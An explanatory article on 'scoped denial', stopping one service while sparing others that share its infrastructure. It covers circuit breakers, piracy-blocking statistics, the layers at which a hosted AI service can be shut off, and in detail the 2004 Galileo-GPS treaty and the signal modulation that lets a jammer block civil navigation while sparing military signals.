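# Disabling One AI System Without Disrupting Others: Galileo, GPS and Shared AI Infrastructure

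## What does it mean to disable one service and spare the others?

Many services share equipment. Thousands of websites can use one internet address, and two AI models can take turns on the same chips. When someone has to stop one of these services because it is dangerous, illegal or malfunctioning, cutting off the shared equipment will stop it, but will also stop the other services, whose users did nothing wrong.

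Scoped denial means disabling a chosen system, service or user while leaving others that share its infrastructure working. Collateral disruption is loss of service by anyone who was not the target. Both ideas predate the current debate about AI. In 2004 the United States and the European Union agreed on signals for Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, that would let the American military jam civilian navigation in a war zone while keeping its own. By 2026 American legislators were proposing compulsory "kill switches" for AI. *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026) quotes Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, on the image behind the phrase, a factory where one big switch shuts off all the machines. Scoped denial tries to avoid using that kind of switch.

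### A fault in the kitchen

Electricity enters a house through a main breaker and then divides into circuits, each with its own smaller breaker. If a toaster short-circuits, the kitchen breaker should open and the main breaker should stay closed, so the lights stay on in the other rooms. Electrical engineers call this selective coordination. Its aim is to "restrict outages to the circuit or equipment affected", according to the US National Electrical Code as quoted in ASCO Power's *Selective Coordination for Power Resilient Commercial Facilities*.

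Breakers have to be coordinated so that only the one nearest a fault trips. The fault current runs through every breaker between the toaster and the street, so all of them detect it and begin to respond. Phillips (2014), in *Don't Be Left In The Dark*, describes an industrial site where an insulation failure on one branch circuit also tripped several breakers further up and blacked out a large part of the facility. Phillips also gives the example of a 70-ampere branch breaker fed by an adjustable 225-ampere breaker. With the larger breaker on its low setting, the smaller one trips alone as long as the fault current stays below about 900 amperes. Above that, both are likely to trip. The high setting widens the range in which only the smaller breaker opens, but an upstream breaker that is too slow or too insensitive leaves the equipment without enough protection. Perfect coordination is rare.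 ABB's *Main definitions* uses "partial selectivity" for coordination that holds only up to a stated current and "total selectivity" for coordination that holds for any overcurrent possible in the installation.

So someone has to choose the separation in advance, and a large enough fault can still defeat it. The wiring also limits how narrow the cut can be. Switching off a toaster at the kitchen breaker also switches off the kettle on the same circuit.

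### Scoring a shutdown

Two numbers describe how well a shutdown worked. The residual share is the fraction of the target's activity that continues after the shutdown, and the collateral share is the fraction of everyone else's use that stops. Both are zero in a perfect scoped denial, while pulling the main breaker gives a residual share of zero and a collateral share of 100 percent.

Suppose a company runs two models, A and B, on the same 50 servers. In a normal hour, A answers 10,000 requests and B answers 40,000. The company is ordered to stop A, and its engineers see three ways to do it.

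| Action (all figures invented) | Requests to A that continue | Residual share | Requests to B that fail | Collateral share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the power to all 50 servers | 0 | 0% | 40,000 | 100% |
| Switch off the 15 servers that hold A, some of which also hold B | 0 | 0% | 6,000 | 15% |
| Remove A from the public interface, overlooking one partner's private connection | 500 | 5% | 0 | 0% |

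The power cut is the worst choice because switching off 15 servers stops A just as completely and does less damage. The choice between the other two depends partly on why A is being disabled. If A is handing out working instructions for a weapon, even 500 requests an hour may be intolerable, and stopping them may justify 6,000 failed requests. A licensing dispute probably would not justify that many. The shares also count every request equally, though one of the 6,000 might come from a hospital, and they mean little without the length of the outage.

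Real shutdowns seldom come with both numbers, though attempts to block pirated football streams are fairly close. In Italy, rights holders report an internet address (the number that locates a machine on the network) or a domain name (the name a user types) to a platform called Piracy Shield, and internet providers must block it within 30 minutes. The regulator does not publish the list of blocked addresses and names. *90th Minute* (Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt it from a leaked copy and checked that copy against two public lookup pages.

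Their figures give a rough idea of the residual share. Of 6,630 blocked names that they could follow over time, 4,039, or 61 percent, later pointed to at least one address that was not on the list. That is closer to an upper limit than an estimate, because the block on the name still stopped anyone who looked it up through a provider that applied the list. For collateral damage, they found 510 working websites unrelated to streaming that were under a block in mid-2025, including those of a car mechanic and a nunnery. This figure is a count rather than a share, and it is low because they could not classify another 804 sites.

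### Telling the target from its neighbours

A shutdown can be only as narrow as the feature that marks the target off from everything around it. The usual features are these:

- Frequency: a jammer can fill one slice of a radio band with noise and leave the next slice clear.
- Place: a mobile operator can switch off the masts in one district.
- Time: an internet provider can block an address for two hours and then release it.
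- Cryptographic key: a satellite broadcaster can stop sending one household the key that unscrambles the picture, although the signal still reaches the dish.
- Account: a cloud company can suspend one customer's login.
- Machine: a technician can unplug one server, or a network operator can block the address that leads to it.

Shutdowns often combine several of these, and one poor fit can undermine the rest, as happened on a large scale in Spain. Since February 2025, Spanish internet providers have blocked addresses linked to pirate streams during matches in LALIGA, the top football league. The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), a nonprofit that measures internet censorship, checked the effects between January and June 2026. According to OONI's *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain*, the blocks were well timed on most networks, beginning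 shortly before a match and ending shortly after it. But many of the blocked addresses belonged to hosting companies that put huge numbers of sites behind each one. During most broadcasts, blocking between 4 and 20 addresses in an hour made more than 400,000 domain names unreachable. A single address at Squarespace, a company that hosts websites, accounted for 18,592 names over the whole period. The sites affected by the blocking included those of Amnesty International and the Australian Senate.

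Blocking by domain name seems more precise than blocking by IP address. Of the 510 unrelated sites that Sommese and colleagues confirmed were blocked in Italy, 508 were affected by 131 blocked addresses and only two by a blocked name. The comparison somewhat favours names, because the researchers assumed that every name on the list belonged to a pirate. Legitimate services can also depend on a blocked name. In October 2024, Google Drive and YouTube went down in Italy for several hours after a rights holder reported a Google subdomain.

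Another weakness of addresses is that the target can change them. A streamer who loses one address can rent another the same day, and the old one may pass to a new customer who inherits the block without knowing it. This happened to a Portuguese hosting provider, which found out only when it lost email contact with its Italian customers. Blocking by a feature that the target can easily change therefore does badly at both disabling the target and sparing others, and it gets worse with time if nobody clears out the list.

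Each of these features must exist before the shutdown order comes, and whoever carries out the order must already be able to use it. Cloud engineers already build such features, though more to contain breakdowns than to carry out orders. AWS's *Use bulkhead architectures*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends dividing a service into separate cells and assigning requests to them by a "partition key", such as a customer's ID number, so that a failure in one cell doesn't affect the others. An operator that has done this can close one cell, but would struggle to divide the service in an afternoon if it had not prepared.

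The same guidance advises choosing a key that follows the natural divisions of the service, where little traffic needs to cross between cells. A government may require a different division. In June 2026, a US order barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic disabled both for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) attributes this to the difficulty of restricting use by nationality alone.

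### The parts of an AI service

Most people use AI as a hosted service, meaning the model runs on a company's machines and the user reaches it over the internet. A request passes through or depends on seven parts.

1. The user account identifies who is asking and, usually, who pays.
2. The access interface takes the request. For a person this is an app or a web page. For another company's software it is an application programming interface, or API, a connection through which one program calls another.
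3. The serving system is the software that loads models onto chips and sends each request to a copy of the right one.
4. The model weights are the learned numbers that make up the model. Whoever holds them and enough computing power can run it.
5. The chips do the arithmetic.
6. The data centre is the building that houses the chips, with their cooling and network connections.
7. The power supply keeps all of it running.

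An operator can interrupt the service at any of these points, sometimes easily. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that a local cut-off is probably "technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable. Vermeer thought doing the same across the world would be almost impossible.

Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) argue in *AI Kill Switches*, a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that every level on the list, from accounts to power, has both narrow and broad actions. An engineer can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre, and a network operator can block one address or many. Broader actions may cause more disruption to others, so they suggest looking for the least disruptive step that will end the incident. They also point out that the party able to take a given action may not be the company that developed the model.

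Disconnecting one chip is physically narrow, but it can affect other models or fail to disable the target. If the chip serves two models, both lose capacity, and if the target has copies on 500 other chips, it keeps running. How precise a cut is depends on how the operator has distributed its models across the machines.

### Which "one AI system"?

An order to stop "one AI system" also has to define that term. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) collected definitions from academic papers, standards and laws, and found many of them inconsistent about where a model ends and a system begins. They propose defining a model as its trained parameters (the weights) and its architecture, which determines how the weights combine, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The European Commission makes a similar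 distinction in its published Q&A on the EU's AI Act, citing a passage of the Act under which a model needs further components, such as a user interface, before it becomes a system.

Disabling "one AI system" might mean disabling a model, wherever it runs, or disabling a product. A product can end while its model continues. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that GPT-4o left the ChatGPT app on 13 February 2026 but remained available through the API. Disabling a product can also leave the original complaint unresolved. When Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023, it objected to the handling of personal data used to train the underlying model. Sun and colleagues observe that the ban applied to the service, while the data may already have been embedded in the model.

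"One service" might instead mean a product that one customer has built on another company's model. A Chinese court convicted the developers of one such app, AlienChat, of producing obscene material. The court blamed the app rather than the underlying model because the developers' additions had led the model to produce that material. By that reasoning, a regulator could close the app and leave the model's other customers alone.

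Or it might mean a single agent, an AI model running with tools and permission to take a series of actions. This is the hardest of the four to pin down. The European Commission notes that "AI agent" has no legal definition and that people use the term for different things. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause catastrophe, points out that several instances of an agent may run at once across machines and organisations, feeding their outputs into other automated processes. Stopping one instance ends the wider activity only if the remaining parts depend on it or somebody can interrupt them too. An operator could shut down the agent named in the order and still face a high residual share.

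The collateral share depends on the choice of target, even when the engineers do the same thing. In the invented example, removing model A from the public interface stopped 9,500 requests an hour, and the collateral share was zero because the target was the model. If the order had instead named one customer, who sent 1,000 of those requests, the other 8,500 would have belonged to bystanders. The collateral share would then have been 17 percent of the 49,000 non-target requests.

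## What did the Galileo agreement separate from what?

An army has trouble stopping only its enemy from navigating by satellite, because navigation satellites broadcast to everyone below them. The same open signal can guide a ferry or a missile. A receiver finds its position by timing signals from at least four satellites and sends nothing back, so the satellites' operator has no list of users and cannot cut one of them off.

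The United States, which runs the Global Positioning System (GPS), handled this problem for years by making the open signal less accurate for everybody. The satellites broadcast deliberate errors, a practice called selective availability, while the American military used a more precise encrypted signal. *The Galileo satellite system and its security implications* (Lindström and Gasparini, 2003) puts the average error at around 100 metres. The White House ended the practice in May 2000. *Galileo and GPS* (Lewis, 2004) attributes the decision largely to a fear that degrading the signal would push other countries to build their own systems.

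The Pentagon next planned to jam civilian GPS with radio noise in any future conflict, but only around the fighting. Flight International quoted the programme's director, Colonel Doug Loverro, on jamming techniques that would "preserve civil use outside the theatre of operations". American troops would switch to the M-code, a new encrypted signal with its power concentrated at frequencies where the civil signal was weak, so that noise aimed at civilian receivers would miss it. M-code receivers would also lock on to it directly. Many older military receivers had to pick up the civil signal first, which made it awkward for their own side to jam that signal.

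American troops inside the war zone would keep their navigation during jamming because their signals used a different frequency, and civilians outside the zone would be too far away to be affected. Civilians inside would lose their navigation along with the enemy. Europe's plans for Galileo threatened the frequency separation that would protect the troops.

### A European signal on top of the M-code

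By 2004, most major construction, surveying, navigation and communications work in Europe relied on GPS in some form, as did many banks. But the US Defense Department guaranteed the service only to itself and certain allied forces, according to AIN's *Agreement on Galileo seen as enhancing GPS* (2007). Lindström and Gasparini cite an estimate that losing GPS would cost European economies between €130 million and €500 million a day. French President Jacques Chirac warned that Europeans risked becoming "vassals" without Galileo, according to DW's *Satellite Accord Gives Galileo the Green Light* (2004).

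Many Americans did not believe this was the real motive. Lewis sees no likelihood of the United States shutting off GPS for Europe, and describes strong suspicions in Washington that Europe wanted commercial advantage or some control over American military activity. But the European worry applied even if the United States was not hostile. Lindström and Gasparini describe a European force on its own mission that loses GPS at a critical moment because the Americans, busy elsewhere, had to shut down the signal.

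The plan for Galileo included an open service, free to anyone, and the Public Regulated Service (PRS), an encrypted service for police, security services and other authorised government users. The European Commission wanted the PRS to keep working in a crisis after the other services had stopped. One of the two PRS signals would use the same frequencies as the M-code and spread its power across them in the same way.

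The Commission had technical reasons for this choice. The band had too little room for every planned signal, these frequencies resisted interference best, and the PRS needed two bands far apart to reach the accuracy its designers wanted. Lindström and Gasparini add a strategic reason: the main alternative would have let the United States jam PRS users whenever it chose. While the two signals overlapped, the United States could not jam the PRS without also jamming the M-code.

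It is unclear whether Europe planned the overlap. According to AIN, Galileo's designers picked the frequency without knowing where the M-code would be. Lewis reports speculation in the United States that they chose it on purpose. Even if the overlap began as an accident, the Commission defended it after the Americans objected. In September 2002 the Commission still considered overlap with GPS inevitable, particularly for secured signals, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *GALILEO, satellite radionavigation programme* (2002).

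### The Wolfowitz letter and the Commission's reply

On 1 December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defence secretary, wrote to several European defence ministers. The news agency AFP quoted the copy addressed to Belgium's minister in *US Warns EU Above Galileo's Possible Military Conflicts* (2001). Wolfowitz warned that any Galileo service in the M-code's spectrum would "significantly complicate" keeping GPS available in a conflict while denying adversaries anything similar. He asked whether the EU intended to build military features into Galileo, and urged the ministers to pass his concerns to their transport colleagues, who were to meet on 7 December.

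That meeting ended without a decision to go ahead. Loyola de Palacio, the European commissioner for transport and energy, complained publicly of American pressure, which she said had increased since the attacks of 11 September. Lindström and Gasparini state that Wolfowitz recommended against deploying Galileo at all. In the milder passages that AFP quoted, he asks Europe to stay out of the M-code's spectrum and expresses confidence that "acceptable solutions can be found".

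The Americans argued that an enemy could use Galileo to guide weapons. Lindström and Gasparini give the example of the Joint Direct Attack Munition, a tail kit that turns an unguided bomb into a precision weapon for an average of $18,000. A hostile state that built something similar could steer it with Galileo's free signal. An encrypted signal that the Americans could not jam would be even more dangerous if an enemy obtained receivers. Lewis notes press reports that China, a partner in the Galileo project, had shown interest in the PRS.

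The Commission answered on 21 January 2002 in an information note, which appears in Times Higher Education's *Response to US action on frequencies to be used by Galileo* (2002). It accepted that jamming one of two signals on the same frequencies would disrupt the other. But it argued that the United States would not need to jam the PRS, because governments would encrypt the signal and approve every user, and a European political body would supervise it. The Commission also accused the United States of trying to protect a world monopoly on secure navigation.

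The Commission also relied heavily on international radio rules, under which no country owns navigation frequencies and a newcomer may share them if it does not disturb the existing user. European studies had found that the PRS would cause no such disturbance. This did not answer Wolfowitz, because the rules concern whether two signals can coexist when both transmit normally. The Pentagon wanted to know whether its own signal would still work if someone deliberately jammed the other.

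Europe and the United States disagreed mainly over how far to trust encryption. Under the European plan, the authorities would know PRS users by name and could trace and disable stolen receivers. Lindström and Gasparini thought smugglers might still move receivers, and an adversary might copy one or break its keys. They also recorded the European reply that GPS had the same weakness, since a dozen non-NATO countries and civilian agencies already had some access to its older military code. Both sides used keys to keep enemies out, but the United States also wanted to be able to jam the European signal if the keys failed.

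In March 2002 European officials suggested a different remedy that would not have changed the frequencies. Frost (2002) reported in the newspaper *European Voice* that the EU would offer a "clear procedure" for jamming or switching off Galileo in regions where American security was at stake. The free signal would be cut first, then the paid commercial signal, leaving the PRS for the security services. A board of member-state representatives would make the decision.

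That procedure could have produced scoped denial, but only with European consent each time, and the PRS would have stayed on. It would also have hurt sales. The Commission was trying to attract investors by promising uninterrupted service, and Frost pointed out that any pledge to interrupt it could undermine their confidence.

### The deal of February 2004

By the summer of 2003 the United States had stopped arguing that Galileo should not exist. In Rome that July, Ralph Braibanti, the chief American negotiator, told the Italian diplomat Gianfranco Aragona that Washington accepted the system as a reality but objected to the overlay. The confidential cable *Galileo*, from the U.S. Embassy in Rome, records their conversation. The Commission had suggested filtering to reduce the problem, or moving the American military signals to another frequency, but Braibanti thought neither was likely to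 work.

Aragona accepted that the Americans needed to jam adversaries, but said that Galileo "must be sold" and that customers would want a robust signal. Braibanti answered that the United States would not risk soldiers' lives to give Europe a robust signal. Another member of the delegation suspected that France wanted the overlay so that it could promise reliable guidance to foreign buyers of its weapons. Aragona rejected that idea, but the embassy was troubled that the Italians also seemed to want at least a partial overlay to guarantee service.

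The Commission conceded on the PRS first. At talks in The Hague in November 2003, it proposed a different signal structure that would resolve the American concern, according to the U.S. State Department's *U.S., EU Working on Global Positioning Systems Agreement* (2004). The open service remained in dispute, because Europe preferred a design that partly overlapped the M-code and the United States proposed one that did not. Times Higher Education's *EU and US fail to agree on interoperability of satellite navigation systems* (2004) reported European fears that the American design would be less accurate for commercial users. The EU accepted the American design on 25 February 2004. Heinz Hilbrecht, the chief European negotiator, told reporters that Galileo's performance would not suffer.

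The United States made concessions too. It agreed to use the same design for a future civil GPS signal, so one receiver could use both systems. Hilbrecht and Braibanti's *Joint Statement between the European Commission (EC) and the United States* (2004) also lists non-discrimination in trade and a promise not to restrict users' access to the open services. Lewis thinks the largest American concession was accepting Galileo as an independent system, after Washington had first called it unnecessary and then proposed making it a subordinate part of GPS. Europe's largest concession was giving up the protection the overlay had provided for the PRS.

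The treaty supports DW's report, two days after the deal, that either side could still disturb civil reception in a war zone. It also gives the Americans more say over future Galileo signals than the European Commission's spokesman, Gilles Gantelet, implied. *EU and US reach agreement over Galileo satellite* (Carstens, 2004) reports him as saying that the Americans had renounced a veto over those signals and "cannot decide to jam our system".

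### What the treaty permits

US Secretary of State Colin Powell, de Palacio and Irish foreign minister Brian Cowen signed the treaty at Dromoland Castle in Ireland on 26 June 2004. The Official Journal of the European Union published the text in 2011 as *Agreement on the promotion, provision and use of Galileo and GPS*.

Article 4(2) has three sentences. The first requires GPS and Galileo to be "radio frequency compatible", meaning neither may cause interference that unacceptably degrades the other's service. The second lifts that duty in war: "This paragraph shall not apply locally to areas of military operations." The third provides that the parties "shall not unduly disrupt or degrade signals available for civil use".

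This wording leaves several questions open. The second sentence suspends the paragraph that contains the ban on undue disruption, so read literally, the ban also lapses inside a war zone. A reading that better protects civilians would keep the ban in force there and forbid jamming that is wider or longer than the operation requires. The treaty does not define "locally" or "unduly", or specify who decides that a place has become an area of military operations. No article requires one party to warn the other before jamming. AIN mentions "specific protocols" for jamming Galileo, but the public text contains none.

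In Article 11(2), the parties state that they intend to prevent hostile use of satellite navigation "while simultaneously preserving services outside areas of hostilities". To that end, their signals must meet a set of "National Security Compatibility" criteria, and in Article 11(3) the parties agree that the designs in the treaty's annex meet them. The firm obligation therefore concerns signal design, which engineers can fix in advance. How either military behaves once a war has started depends mostly on the looser language of Article 4(2).

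The criteria are secret. They fill three documents dated 9 June 2004. Under the annex, only the United States and member states that have an agreement with it on protecting military or classified information may read them. Member states without such an agreement had to accept criteria they had no right to read. The Commission had negotiated the deal, but even its officials needed a security clearance to see the second document, and for the time being they received only "oral and visual access" to it. Outsiders can see which signals met the criteria, but not how much jamming the M-code has to withstand.

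Under Articles 11(5) and 11(6), a party that wants to alter its signals later must notify the other in writing through diplomatic channels. The other then has three months to object on grounds of national security compatibility or ordinary radio interference. If it stays silent, it may not oppose the change. If it objects, the two sides must consult without delay and check the new design against the agreed criteria. This is weaker than a veto, since the objection must rest on those criteria. Still, the articles require the EU to check with Washington first, although Gantelet had told Carstens that it could develop new signals without doing so. If the parties still disagree after consulting, the treaty's only remedy for such a dispute is further consultation.

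### Who keeps a signal when the jamming starts

The agreement is often summarized as letting the United States jam Galileo without affecting GPS. Via Satellite's *U.S., EU Reach Satellite-Navigation Agreement* (2004), relying on wire reports, described one side jamming the other's signal in a limited area "without wiping out the other signal entirely". This suggests that the agreement separated a European system from an American one, and that drivers and pilots in the area would switch to GPS when Galileo went down.

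The agreement separated the M-code, the military GPS signal, from the civil GPS and Galileo signals. According to AIN, the Pentagon aimed to jam civil GPS and all the Galileo signals together, and a February 2004 report in Times Higher Education also says the United States would try to jam every civilian system during a conflict. The annex places the two open services around the same frequency, 1575.42 megahertz, so noise that blocks one will block the other. The M-code has the same centre frequency but carries most of its power further from it. The usual summary, that the agreement separated Galileo from GPS, also fits poorly with the treaty's wording, because Article 2 defines "GPS" as the civil service, which the Americans planned to jam.

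| Signal | Main users | Inside the jammed area | Beyond the jammer's reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-code | US military and its allies | Keeps working | Keeps working |
| Civil GPS | Anyone | Lost | Keeps working |
| Galileo open service | Anyone | Lost | Keeps working |
| PRS | Authorised European government users | Lost if the jammer targets it too | Keeps working |

The PRS has a different entry because the new design moved it away from both the M-code and the open signals. A European force could therefore jam the open services and keep using the PRS, much as the Americans could with the M-code. But an American force could now also jam the PRS without losing its own signal. Article 11(8) commits the parties only to "study the means to protect" such government services.

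The common signal lets civilians use both systems' open signals with one receiver. Hilbrecht said before the signing that if one system broke down or its operator shut it off for security reasons, a user with a combined receiver "would not even realize", according to Times Higher Education's *U.S., EU to Sign Landmark GPS-Galileo Agreement* (2004). That holds when the fault is in one set of satellites, but not for jamming, because the common design also lets one jammer block both open signals.

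Only distance from the jammer, not frequency, protects civilians outside the war zone. If the noise spreads further than its operators intended, these civilians lose both services at once. The collateral share of such a jam depends on the area considered. It may be tiny when measured against all civilian satellite navigation in the world, but could approach 100 percent within the jammed district.

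### Why the argument could not wait

All this had to happen before Europe launched its satellites, because engineers build signals into a satellite's transmitters and the receivers on the ground, and Galileo's planners expected each satellite to last ten years. Braibanti was already warning in Rome that the Commission's timetable for design decisions might lock in a structure that damaged American operations. The American design was further along, and in early 2003 Lindström and Gasparini expected the first satellites with the M-code to launch from that year onwards. This helps explain why Washington was so reluctant to move its own signal.

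Europe also had a deadline. It had applied for Galileo's frequencies on 13 February 2001, and international rules gave it five years to launch a satellite that transmitted on them. If it didn't, its claim would lapse. The first Galileo test satellite went into orbit on 28 December 2005, less than seven weeks before the deadline.

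## How can a jammer hit one signal and miss another in the same band?

Civil GPS, the M-code, Galileo's open service and the PRS are all centred on 1575.42 megahertz (MHz). Galileo had no suitable separate frequency to use. According to *Inside Galileo*, an Inside GNSS column by Günter Hein, one of Europe's signal designers, the only free slots were about 4 MHz wide, too narrow for a signal to match the accuracy of GPS.

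The designers gave every signal the same centre frequency but concentrated each one's power at a different distance from it. Because of this spectral separation, noise in the middle of the band does little harm to signals with most of their power near the edges.

### From a plain wave to a split signal

A plain radio wave has all its power at one frequency. A receiver cannot use it to measure distance, because every cycle is identical. A GPS satellite therefore inverts the wave at irregular moments, following a known sequence of +1s and −1s called "chips". The receiver generates the same sequence and shifts it in time until it matches the incoming signal, which gives the time of arrival.

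Flipping the wave, a method called binary phase shift keying (BPSK), also spreads its power over nearby frequencies. Civil GPS sends 1.023 million chips a second. About 90 percent of its power falls in a single hump, which is highest at the centre frequency and drops to zero 1.023 MHz to either side, with weaker ripples beyond. A higher chip rate makes the hump wider.

The M-code and the Galileo signals add one more step, binary offset carrier (BOC) modulation. The satellite multiplies the chips by a subcarrier, a square wave that switches regularly between +1 and −1. Multiplying two waves produces waves at the sum and difference of their frequencies, so the single hump becomes two, one above the centre and one below. Ávila Rodríguez (2011), in *Binary Offset Carrier (BOC)*, compares the result to two BPSK signals, each with half the power, one shifted up and the other down by the subcarrier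 frequency.

In the shorthand BOC(m,n), the subcarrier runs at m × 1.023 MHz and the satellite sends n × 1.023 million chips a second. In BOC(1,1), the square wave completes one cycle per chip, so the satellite sends a chip of +1 as +1, −1 and a chip of −1 as −1, +1. The M-code is BOC(10,5), with a subcarrier of 10.23 MHz and 5.115 million chips a second. Its square wave completes two cycles per chip, so a chip of +1 becomes +1, −1, +1, −1.

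Designers can also shift the square wave by a quarter of a cycle, which they call cosine phasing. One cycle then runs +1, −1, −1, +1, and more of the power moves away from the center frequency. The PRS uses cosine phasing.

The treaty's annex, as printed in the Official Journal of the European Union, sets a modulation for each signal. The humps in the table follow from standard spectrum formulas, most of which appear in *Description of systems and networks in the radionavigation-satellite service* (2024), published by the ITU, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies.

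| Signal | Modulation in the annex | Where most of the power falls |
|---|---|---|
| Civil GPS | BPSK, 1.023 million chips a second | One hump, reaching 1.0 MHz either side of the centre |
| Galileo open service | BOC(1,1) | Two humps, each from 0 to 2.0 MHz out |
| Older military GPS code | BPSK, 10.23 million chips a second | One hump, reaching 10.2 MHz either side of the centre |
| M-code | BOC(10,5) | Two humps, each from 5.1 to 15.3 MHz out |
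| PRS | Cosine BOC(15,2.5) | Two humps, each from 12.8 to 17.9 MHz out |

The two open signals occupy almost the same frequencies, with a gap of about 3 MHz between them and the M-code, but the PRS overlaps the outer part of the M-code. Because the ripples continue past the humps, every signal also has a little power at the frequencies the others use.

The European plan of September 2002 used sine-phased BOC(14,2) for the PRS, which put more of the signal's power on the M-code's side. Ávila Rodríguez (2008), in *On Generalized Signal Waveforms for Satellite Navigation*, writes that engineers also considered moving the whole PRS to the upper end of the band, centred on 1593.834 MHz, before they settled on cosine BOC(15,2.5). Hein's column describes BOC(15,2.5) as part of the open service, but the treaty assigns it to the PRS.

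### How much of the noise gets in

A receiver multiplies whatever reaches its antenna by its own copy of the signal it wants. This gathers the wanted signal into a narrow spike, while noise stays spread out. Noise does the most harm at frequencies where the wanted signal has most of its power. The spectral separation coefficient, κ, measures how far the two overlap:

κ = ∫ J(f) × S(f) df, over the receiver's bandwidth

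J(f) and S(f) describe how the jammer's power and the wanted signal's power are distributed across frequencies, each scaled to total one. κ is the product of the two at each frequency, added up across the range that the receiver lets in. It is large if both have their power at the same frequencies, and small if one is strong only where the other is weak.

Betz and Goldstein, in *Candidate Designs for an Additional Civil Signal in GPS Spectral Bands*, show how the coefficient affects a receiver. (John Betz developed the M-code's modulation.) If the receiver takes in nearly all of the wanted signal, their formula reduces to:

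Effective noise = N₀ + P × κ

N₀ is the background noise, and P is the interfering power that reaches the receiver. The formula applies both to satellites sharing a band and to jamming. When satellites share a band, P is their own faint power, and Hein reports that the two sides agreed to limit the worst-case damage to 0.1 decibels, equivalent to about 2 percent more noise. A jammer can make P thousands of times larger.

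Engineers express these quantities in decibels (dB). A difference of 10 dB is a factor of 10 and 20 dB is a factor of 100, so adding decibels multiplies the underlying numbers.

Suppose a civil receiver and an M-code receiver stand side by side, and a jammer transmits noise with the same spectrum as the civil GPS signal. Each receiver gets a trillionth of a watt of this noise, or −120 decibels relative to one watt (dBW), which is about 7,000 times the minimum power that the ITU lists for the civil GPS signal at the ground. The coefficients below come from Ávila Rodríguez, and the background noise is Betz and Goldstein's estimate for a civil receiver, applied to both receivers for simplicity.

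| | Civil GPS receiver | M-code receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming power received | −120 dBW | −120 dBW |
| Separation coefficient | −61.8 dB | −87.1 dB |
| Noise added, per hertz | −181.8 dBW | −207.1 dBW |
| Background noise, per hertz | −197.1 dBW | −197.1 dBW |
| Effective noise compared with background | 35 times as high | 1.1 times as high |

The same jammer raises the noise 35-fold in the civil receiver and by a tenth in the M-code receiver. The coefficients treat each spectrum as smooth, which is only approximately true of civil GPS because its short code repeats every millisecond.

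This result depends on the jammer as well as the signals. A jammer that spread its noise evenly over 24 MHz would have a coefficient of about −74 dB against either receiver, and the M-code would lose its advantage. Noise concentrated at the exact centre would miss the M-code, which has no power there, but a receiver can filter out a single frequency, and Galileo's open signal also has a gap at the centre. The noise has to cover a megahertz or two on each side of the centre to block both open signals reliably.

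### From decibels to kilometres

In free space, a radio signal's power falls with the square of the distance. If two receivers' coefficients differ by D decibels, a jammer has to be 10^(D/20) times closer to the better-protected one to do the same damage. Between civil GPS and the M-code, D is 25.3, so it has to be about 18 times closer.

Imagine that the jammer in the example is strong enough to disable civil GPS receivers out to 50 kilometres, and that every kind of receiver fails at the same level of added noise. The other receivers would then fail at these distances:

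| Receiver | Coefficient against this jammer | Fails within |
|---|---|---|
| Civil GPS | −61.8 dB | 50 km |
| Galileo open service, BOC(1,1) | −67.8 dB | 25 km |
| Older military GPS code | −69.9 dB | 20 km |
| Dropped Galileo open-service design, BOC(2,2) | −73.7 dB | 13 km |
| M-code | −87.1 dB | 2.7 km |
| PRS | −99.1 dB | 0.7 km |

The row for the older military code helps explain why the Pentagon wanted a new signal. With that code, American troops would have lost navigation within 20 kilometres of their own jammer. The M-code reduces the distance to 2.7 kilometres. Spectral separation lets receivers work closer to a jammer, but one that is close enough will fail whatever modulation its signal uses.

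To deny civil GPS out to 100 kilometres instead of 50, the operator needs four times the power, which also doubles the radius within which the M-code fails, to 5.4 kilometres. Terrain can bring the two radii closer together. Near the ground, jamming power can fall with the fourth power of distance rather than the square, in which case the ratio between the radii shrinks from 18 to about 4. Directional antennas help because they can reject noise from the horizon.

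The PRS row shows that a European force could jam the open signals with even less damage to its own navigation than an American force would suffer. To jam the PRS, the Americans would need noise with a different spectrum. Ávila Rodríguez gives noise with the PRS's own spectrum a coefficient of −68.5 dB against the PRS and −88.9 dB against the M-code, so its range is about 10 times longer against the PRS. A jammer that disabled the PRS out to 50 kilometres would disable the M-code out to about 5.

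An enemy can exploit the same separation. Noise shaped like the M-code has a coefficient of −71.7 dB against M-code receivers and −87.1 dB against civil ones, so it would disable military receivers at about six times the distance at which it would disable civil ones. The modulation protects American troops from American jamming of the civil signals, but they need other defences against an enemy who jams the M-code.

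### The open-service design that Washington rejected

When the Commission moved the PRS in November 2003, it also presented a new design for the open service. Flight International quoted an American official who said this signal would have a "significant impact on military operations". Another official said the problem was that the new signal would require tens of kilometres between jammers and receivers on the battlefield.

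The design was probably BOC(2,2) or BOC(1.5,1.5), which Ávila Rodríguez lists among the predecessors of BOC(1,1). BOC(2,2) has its humps twice as far from the centre as BOC(1,1), so noise in the middle of the band is less effective against it. In the example, that noise disables BOC(2,2) receivers only out to 13 kilometres. Extending this to 50 kilometres would take about 15 times the power, and the M-code would then fail within 11 kilometres of the jammer. With a 100-kilometre zone, the M-code would fail within 21 kilometres.

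With BOC(1,1), the operator needs only four times the original power to disable Galileo's open service out to 50 kilometres, and the M-code fails within 5.4 kilometres of the jammer. The agreed design therefore halves the distance that American troops must keep from their own jammer. These figures are illustrative because the negotiators' criteria are secret, but they roughly match the official's "tens of kilometres".

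Accounts of the talks disagree about whether the American proposal overlapped the M-code. The U.S. State Department described the proposal as avoiding the M-code, whereas Flight International reported that it partly overlaid the M-code and that Washington considered this a significant gesture. "We're trying to decide how much pain we can stand," one American official told the magazine. Both descriptions could be defended because every design under discussion overlapped the M-code a little, and the negotiators were arguing about how many decibels of overlap to accept.

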